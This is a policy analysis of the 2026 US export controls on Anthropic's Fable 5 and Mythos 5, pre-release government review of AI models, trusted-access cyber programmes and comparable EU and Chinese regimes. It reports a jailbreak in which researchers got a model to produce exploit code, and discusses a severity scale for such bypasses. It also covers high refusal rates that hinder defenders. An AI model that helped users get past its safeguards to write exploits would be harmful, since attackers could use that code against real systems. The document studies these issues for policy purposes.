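Early commentators had to guess which law Lutnick had used, because neither side had published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed to the power to control exports that might help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. That turned out to be wrong. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in it:

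- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

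Reuters reported that Lutnick feared foreign military intelligence might use the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are fair, because he named the type of risk the regulation requires but offered no facts about who was likely to use the models or for what.

The document was an "is informed" letter. BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, including Nvidia, but those dealt with sales to China and often with specific buyers there. The letter to Anthropic covered two products and every foreign customer. BIS doesn't publish these letters, and Just Security notes that they often precede broader public restrictions.

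### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June.

US officials thought the finding was grave. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". According to Sacks, whose account also appeared in Fortune (2026), Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the administration acted reluctantly. Another official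 blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could produce the same results. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, those particular results gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models on the market.

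The comparison is limited because Anthropic ran it on its own product and it covers only what Amazon obtained, which may be less than a more determined attacker could. Officials may have reasoned that if researchers got past the safeguards within two days, a foreign intelligence service might get much further in two months. That worry is reasonable, since the model behind the safeguards can exploit software better than all but the most skilled human experts. But the same worry applies to any capable model with imperfect safeguards, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models.

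Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had considered too weak. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not explain how the two assessments fit together, and CAISI may have done the tests that Anthropic cites only after the letter went out.

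Later that month, the research group FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that Fable 5's safeguards were among the two strongest. Anthropic had improved the safeguards by then, so the result is only weak evidence about the version that Amazon tested.

Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the export control was connected to that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out.

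### How the controls ended

Anthropic and government staff met almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, addressed to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the organisations were American and that they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

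Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The second letter did not cover Fable 5, so for four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could officially use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5.

Lutnick announced on 30 June that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible, and it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

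As its part of the settlement, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, notify officials quickly of serious bypasses, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic says that this list mixes existing work with new proposals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter as recording a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further detail. It is unclear whether any of this is legally binding, and the government's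 most obvious response to a broken promise would be another letter.

The government had restricted Fable 5 by nationality, but the settlement dealt with the model's safeguards. Neither the new classifier nor these promises barred foreigners from using it, and customers abroad regained access on the same day as Americans.

### A scale for bypasses

Part of the argument in June was about how severe a jailbreak (a method of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) has to be before anyone should withdraw the model. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard score software companies use for the severity of ordinary security flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

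The draft asks four questions about a bypass:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with tools that are already widely available?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and how many attempts does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can somebody else find or obtain the method?

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) lists five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question, because weaker models gave the same results, and on the second, because the method was narrow. Anthropic's example of a critical case is a bypass that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The company promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms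 a case of that severity.

The first question makes sense for estimating added harm, but the answer depends on competitors' models. The same bypass of the same model's safeguards would be rated less severe a year later if competitors had released equally capable models with worse safeguards. The developer could then truthfully call the bypass minor even though the industry as a whole had become less safe.

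The draft also comes from companies that would lose money if the government recalled a model, and it sets no level at which the government should step in. It would still have been useful on 12 June, because Amodei and the officials spent part of their calls arguing about whether a narrow bypass was as dangerous as a general one.

### Speed and bluntness

The Commerce Department could go from a warning on Thursday to a worldwide shutdown on Friday night because an "is informed" letter needs little procedure. Kessler testified that, unlike a licence application, the letter to Anthropic neither had nor required interagency review.

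BIS's ability to act quickly, without first collecting public comments, would be valuable in an emergency, such as attackers using a general bypass to shut down hospitals. But the letter set no end date, and the department had published no criteria for lifting the controls. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what those criteria were, who would decide, and whether less capable or open-weight models could do the same things (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

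In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them. As an intermediate step, the government could have asked Anthropic to set the classifiers to block nearly all security work for a few weeks, or to limit such work to customers it had already vetted. Fable 5 would then have been more annoying for programmers but still usable for everyone else.

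Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order only to foreigners, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a nurse in Toronto lost access. A foreign intelligence service could have tried to gain access through an American's account. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws. Reuters reported that more than 80 people, including security leaders from Nvidia, Adobe and other firms, asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

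### Sorting users by nationality

A provider can block most users in a country by their internet addresses, although some will get around the block. A rule about nationality is much harder to apply, because an internet address doesn't show a user's citizenship. The letter of 12 June required both kinds of check. The table applies the letter's wording to some hypothetical users, assuming, as Lutnick did, that using a model counts as an export.

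| User | Licence needed? | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in San Jose | No | Citizenship and location |
| French citizen in Boston with permanent US residence | No | Immigration status and location |
| Canadian engineer in San Jose on a work visa | Yes | Immigration status |
| Canadian developer in Toronto | Yes | Location is enough |
| American citizen on a business trip to Lyon | Yes, on the letter's wording | Location is enough |

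A passport check would wrongly exclude the French citizen in Boston, so the provider would also need proof of residence status. It would also have to keep checking users' locations, because people travel.

Individual subscribers are the easiest to check. The provider could ask each one for an identity document, compare it with a live photograph and store the result. Business customers are harder to check because a company typically buys access for a whole department, and the provider may see only the company's account, not which employee typed a given request. The employer would have to check its staff and promise to keep out anyone not permitted to use the model.

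Requests that come through other companies' software are even harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that call the models indirectly. A foreign employee might unknowingly use a controlled model when a customer database sends text to it for a summary. Some software also switches to the newest model automatically. To block only the forbidden requests, each company in the chain would have to know who its users are and stop those requests before they reached the model.

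Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and even a good screening system would make many mistakes at that scale. A provider that misjudged 1% of 100 million users would wrongly admit or refuse a million people. Because the letter cited criminal and civil penalties and the company had minutes or hours to act, a complete shutdown was the safe choice.

Selective access would inconvenience users and reduce their privacy. They would have to give identity documents, which thieves want, to a company that may also hold their medical questions or unpublished work. Even American citizens could lose access if they had no current passport. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply. The company could therefore find it easier to separate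 foreigners from Americans next time, which would make another such order less disruptive for Americans and so politically easier to issue.

### Foreign employees and foreign customers

Under the deemed-export rule, a chip designer might need a licence to share an ordinary controlled technical file with a Chinese engineer but not with a Canadian one. Lutnick's requirement covered the whole world, so under the same rule Anthropic needed permission for colleagues from any foreign country, unless they had permanent residence or another protected status.

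Rozenshtein points out that such a control might also bar some of the researchers a company needs to fix the safeguards that worry the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks after the original letter, which was a long delay for a company that was supposed to be correcting an urgent fault, although its American staff could continue working. Rozenshtein also expects a lasting rule of this kind to make it very difficult for American laboratories to recruit from abroad.

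Customers abroad lost access without notice to a service they had built into their work. They could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, but a new model can behave differently on the same task, and a bank or hospital may need to test it before relying on it. Greenberg Traurig warns that a customer may also need to review its data rules and its promises to its own clients before switching.

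Evidence of lost trust is easier to find than evidence of lost sales. Lawfare describes the damage as difficult to repair and notes that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". According to DW, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that his country would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. These statements don't show how many customers left, and some who had threatened to leave may well have stayed, since Fable 5 came back within three weeks.

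### Did the directive exceed the law?

Lutnick's legal position depends partly on what he was controlling. US export law defines controlled "technology" as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. In Rozenshtein's view, the weights fit this definition best, because they are the actual technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have applied to foreign employees who work with them and let customers keep using the model.

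Customers do receive the model's answers. Just Security has argued that an answer containing code for a missile guidance system might itself be controlled technology. This theory avoids the question of whether anything crosses the border, since the answer plainly does. However, it would cover only a small share of what people ask a chatbot, and Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves. Mayer Brown adds that he did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

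On the widest reading, letting a foreigner use the model at all counts as exporting it. BIS had long taken the opposite view of rented software. The deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology was not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

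The government could answer that distillation makes AI models different. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may gradually reveal part of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The argument has some force for customers who send millions of automated questions, but it doesn't seem to apply to someone in Montreal who asks for help with a contract. Distillation was also not the problem that Amazon had reported.

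The order also doesn't match the regulation. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in certain countries, and Mayer Brown calls its use for a worldwide licence requirement "without precedent". The order leaves out American accounts, even though an intelligence officer can borrow or buy one. This weakens the argument officials could make that they had to exclude everyone abroad because Anthropic couldn't tell a Canadian lawyer from a Chinese intelligence officer.

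The 2018 Act better supports the department's procedure, because it expressly mentions informing a person of a licence requirement as a form of interim control. But it applies to technologies the government has identified as emerging or foundational. The House members asked whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process before putting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in that category.

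Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the text of the letter was public. Now that the text is available, the case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights still looks reasonable, but the order's largest effect was to cut off ordinary customers, and the case for that looks weak.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depended on Fable 5. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

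Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and asked the court to set the directive aside. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also relied on the latter law's exemption for "informational materials", which protects the exchange of items such as books and films across borders. Whether the exemption covers a model's answers is an open question.

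Better identity checks would have solved only part of Legion's problem. Its American staff could have kept using the model, but its Canadian developers would still have needed a licence. Such an order can therefore cut off part of an American company's workforce from a model even if the provider complies perfectly.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No court decided that question in the case, and limits on judicial review of export decisions could have made a ruling hard to get even if Legion had continued.

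BIS has not given up the power it claimed. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS could still restrict a model whose developer skipped the voluntary review process that the president set up in June, and that companies now knew this. As a more regular approach, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in a temporary category on the control list, so that developers could check a model against the list before releasing it. In November, BIS instead removed from the list the only entry that had covered AI models.

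## Government review before a model is released

The voluntary review that Kessler mentioned, in which the government sees certain models before other outsiders do, comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Officials have kept the detailed terms secret, so most of what is known comes from the order itself, leaks to reporters and how companies have released models since.

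### How the order works

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to design the review. They were the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency CISA, which is separate from CAISI). They had to consult several White House advisers and the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI. The process works as follows:

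1. Officials build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on would reach the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
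5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. As the order is worded, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the review unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have exclusive access, and it gives officials no say over the public release date.

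Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This only stops officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a licence. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, and Lutnick claimed such a power ten days later.

Developers get few procedural rights in return for taking part. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for the government's answers, and that developers can do little to challenge a designation because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Tillipman (2026) observes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the NSA director could apparently even designate a model whose developer never asked.

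Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours before, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures. That draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable", and this history suggests the latter.

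### What officials have disclosed

Officials finished the framework around the start of August and went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explained the secrecy by saying the White House wasn't going to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

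Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part, so no single office is in charge. The government encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, because testing them gives more accurate results, though it leaves developers less time to fix anything.

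Open models are exempt from the review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model after a bad test result. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because a voluntary American review would slow down American companies without covering the Chinese developers they compete with.

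The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns that include which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The testing agreements with CAISI

The government had access to unreleased models well before the order. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them and that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's AI policy. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

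CAISI also examines versions of models with weakened safeguards, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. An ordinary version might refuse to write an attack program, and testers would learn only that the refusal worked. With a version that refuses less, they can see what someone who stole the weights or used an effective jailbreak could get from the model.

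These agreements don't give CAISI a veto over a release or a role in choosing the first customers. Under the order, the NSA makes the important decision and CAISI's parent institute is only consulted. Tillipman thinks this was the wrong design because, although the NSA knows the most about cyber threats, a standards agency is better placed to run a test that affects who can sell what. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

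### The release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's explanation that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and limited the launch "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

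It is not entirely clear who approved the first customers. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it asked for permission or only passed on a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. If Stratfor is right, officials decided which companies could buy a commercial product before the framework for such decisions existed.

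The request also went further than the order. Section 3 lets the government preview a model before the trusted partners do and help choose those partners, but OpenAI had to wait for officials before releasing the model to the public. The delay lasted only about 12 days, but that is a long time in a market where several companies release competing models within weeks of one another.

Other releases have been slow too, but it is harder to tell how much of the delay to attribute to the government, since a developer may stage a release for its own reasons. Google missed its June target for Gemini 3.5 Pro. In eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*, a spokesperson mentions both continued testing with partners and talks with the US government, without blaming either. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests after finding that the model might be able to break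 into well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when the model launched in September, a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's own security programme got it first.

### How voluntary is it?

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require a permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is probably true of a formal permit. But an export control letter rests on a statute, whether or not Lutnick used it properly, and a developer deciding whether to agree to a "request" has to consider that letter.

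Both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation criticize the system as de facto licensing. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the Fable 5 shutdown and the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence. Several bills in Congress would make review compulsory, but none has passed.

The Anthropic case is weaker evidence of a threat than Kessler's warning to developers who skip the review process. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw a model that the government had already tested and approved, which is different from refusing a review. No developer is known to have refused one outright. The case does suggest that taking part in a review doesn't protect a company afterwards.

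The government can also apply milder pressure as a customer. Tillipman describes how an agency could rate bidders higher for having gone through the review, without requiring it. Once every serious bidder has done so, the agency can make it a minimum condition. FedRAMP, the security programme for cloud services, grew from guidance into a practical requirement in roughly this way, and Congress later wrote it into law. The pressure can also reach developers that never sell to the government, because contractors who build products on their models have to meet the agencies' terms.

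A company's freedom to refuse therefore depends on what it could lose. OpenAI and Google want federal contracts and have customers worldwide. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not signed a testing agreement by late June, when the White House was pressing it to join. A small developer of open models can ignore the whole process.

A formal licensing system might suit some developers better than voluntary review. The licensing authority would normally have to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal, which a court could examine. Voluntary review offers none of these protections, although a company that feels unable to decline it needs them just as much.

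### How companies choose their trusted users

Anthropic and OpenAI already give some customers models, or versions of models, that others can't use. Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing itself and was expanding the group on the day Trump signed the order. For part of the summer, though, the Commerce Department had the final say over who could use Mythos 5.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now goes by the name Daybreak. It has two tiers for people who do authorised security work:

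- Daybreak Blue makes some models refuse fewer requests, for tasks such as reviewing code or analysing malware. Individuals can apply if they are adults with a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key.
- Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity, for tasks such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Only businesses and other organisations can apply, and the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval.

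The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. Blue members also get no reduction in refusals on Astra or OpenAI's other most recent models, so a small security firm on that tier must choose between the newest model and a more helpful one.

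OpenAI decides who gets access, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The company considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours large organisations and well-known researchers over someone who wants to protect a school's network.

In August, OpenAI said on its help page that applicants could not retry or appeal verification, and that support staff could not change or explain a result. It also apologised there for an error in the verification process that had led it to remove some individuals' access. It invited those who received an email about the error to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. A private company may choose its customers, but an unexplained refusal has more serious consequences when the product is one of the better defences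 against attackers with similar tools.

### Should defenders go first?

When a new model makes flaws much easier to find, releasing it to everybody at once favours attackers, because they need only one flaw that still works, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and get everyone to install it. A head start gives defenders time to repair at least the worst flaws. *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) makes this argument and warns that the 30 days in the order may be too short. It would give early access first to vetted teams at agencies such as the NSA, CISA and the FBI, and possibly to some private operators of critical infrastructure.

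Some of the benefit reaches people who have no access. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. Google fixed a high-severity flaw, which protects anyone who updates the browser. The order also created a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, which could extend this benefit to other software.

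But a hospital with a custom patient database, or a water company with 20-year-old control software, gains little from a safer browser. Somebody has to examine those systems themselves, and the people responsible for them are unlikely to be in the first group of trusted partners. Early access for others can also leave them worse off for a while. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack organisations that haven't installed the fix, which are likely to include small ones with a single overworked technician.

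The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But a model may not help a hospital with nobody to act on its findings. The order does not mention foreign hospitals, although many of them run the same software.

Early access also carries security risks. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that unauthorised users had already reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, and it warns that attackers could use a stolen list of unrepaired flaws as a guide. Each additional partner makes such a leak more likely, which is a reason to keep the first group small and, for the sake of everyone outside it, to keep the head start short.

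A head start therefore seems most useful for widely used software whose maker can repair it quickly. Ordinary models may also refuse to help defenders outside the programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates across frontier models. These refusals occur because developers are trying to block hackers, who make much the same requests.

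### Review in the European Union and China

The European Union is more open about its powers but less likely to see a model before release. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient to show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. A developer that refuses risks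 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can contest the fine in court.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, and these two articles don't entitle officials to use the model before other customers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that only the Commission enforces the rules for such models. Companies can voluntarily sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with them. RUSI points out that the code calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and finds that laboratories hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

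Under measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of them should be acceptable. The first group of risks on the list concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

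| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order, voluntary | Statute | Government measures, compulsory |
| Models covered | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities; threshold classified | General-purpose models, with extra duties if they pose systemic risk | Public services in mainland China that could influence opinion |
| When | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | When the Commission makes a reasoned request | Before the public launch |
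| Who decides | Director of the NSA | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the order, but BIS may use export controls | Fine | It may not offer the service to the public |

The American system is the only one of the three built around giving defenders a head start. The Commission would struggle to act within days because of the consultation and deadlines, while BIS took about a day to stop Fable 5. But a developer in Europe can read the rules in advance and knows roughly what penalty a refusal would bring.

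### RUSI's objections

RUSI accepts that frontier models raise real security questions and that tiered access can be sensible. It objects that a few people now settle those questions in private, and it expects this to lead to what it calls fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

The RUSI paper uses "fragmentation" to mean that every company and government sets its own tiers, with no shared idea of what "trusted partner" or "adequate access" means. Some security researchers told RUSI that they didn't understand what kind of access they had been given. Companies can experiment with tiers and still describe them in the same terms, so the need to experiment doesn't justify this confusion. It could still be too early to fix a standard for the tiers themselves, since different work needs different access. OpenAI has rearranged its tiers several times as its models changed, and an official standard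 might have frozen the first attempt.

The objection about exclusion mainly concerns other countries. RUSI fears that America's allies will conclude they can't rely on American models. The government's previews have done allies little harm so far, since GPT-5.6 was cleared for wider release within two weeks. An export control, rather than a preview, cut off foreign users of Fable 5. The objection would be stronger if preview partners got a longer head start, or if officials admitted only American partners. As of 4 August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify.

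RUSI considers capture the most serious of the three. It uses the word in an unusual sense, to mean a government gaining influence over companies by negotiating with each separately. A laboratory just designated a supply-chain risk, for instance, would find it hard to refuse an official's request. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a release to help a competitor. Neither is known to have happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

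However, the industry's objections got the access period cut from 90 days to 30, and OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the order. This suggests capture in the more usual sense, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the framework are large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A start-up that may soon have a covered model can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen.

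The best defence of the secrecy is that developers could train their models to do well on a published test and attackers could learn from its methods. Tillipman accepts this argument for test questions and threat information but not for the rest. She proposes that CAISI publish the standard and the general method, that accredited outside assessors do some of the testing, and that the NSA supply the secret material in a confidential annex. RUSI likewise wants published criteria for what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do. It concedes that standards bodies work slowly and suggests agreeing on minimum disclosures first. The White House could begin by publishing the unclassified framework, which it has already shown to several companies.

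## Priority orders for computing power and AI services

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the US government move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. If the armed forces suddenly need thousands of chips that cloud companies have already rented out, they can use the act, wait or outbid other customers. Reviewing a model before its release doesn't give officials the computing power to run it.

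Most use of the Act is routine, despite its reputation as an emergency power for taking over factories. According to Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), the Defense Department uses the Act's priority power more than 300,000 times a year. Congress originally also gave the president the power to requisition property, but let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government can therefore use the Act to have its orders filled before those of a data centre's other customers, but not to seize the data centre.

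### How the queue works

Title I of the Act gives the president two powers. The first is to issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a defence contract it is capable of performing and to perform it before any other work. The second is to allocate materials, services and facilities, which can mean dividing up a whole supply rather than moving one buyer forward. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used allocation to keep certain masks and gloves in the country. For cloud computing, allocation could require every large provider to set aside some of its chips for defence before any particular order arrived.

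Before controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The wording that Baker quotes requires them only for controlling civilian distribution. Practice fits that narrower reading, since presidents don't make a finding of scarcity for each of 300,000 orders a year.

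BIS also runs the main system for priority orders. Its regulations create two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. Orders with the same rating have equal priority. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense decides which programmes get a DX rating, and few do. A rated order must state its rating and a specific delivery date, so "as soon as possible" is not enough.

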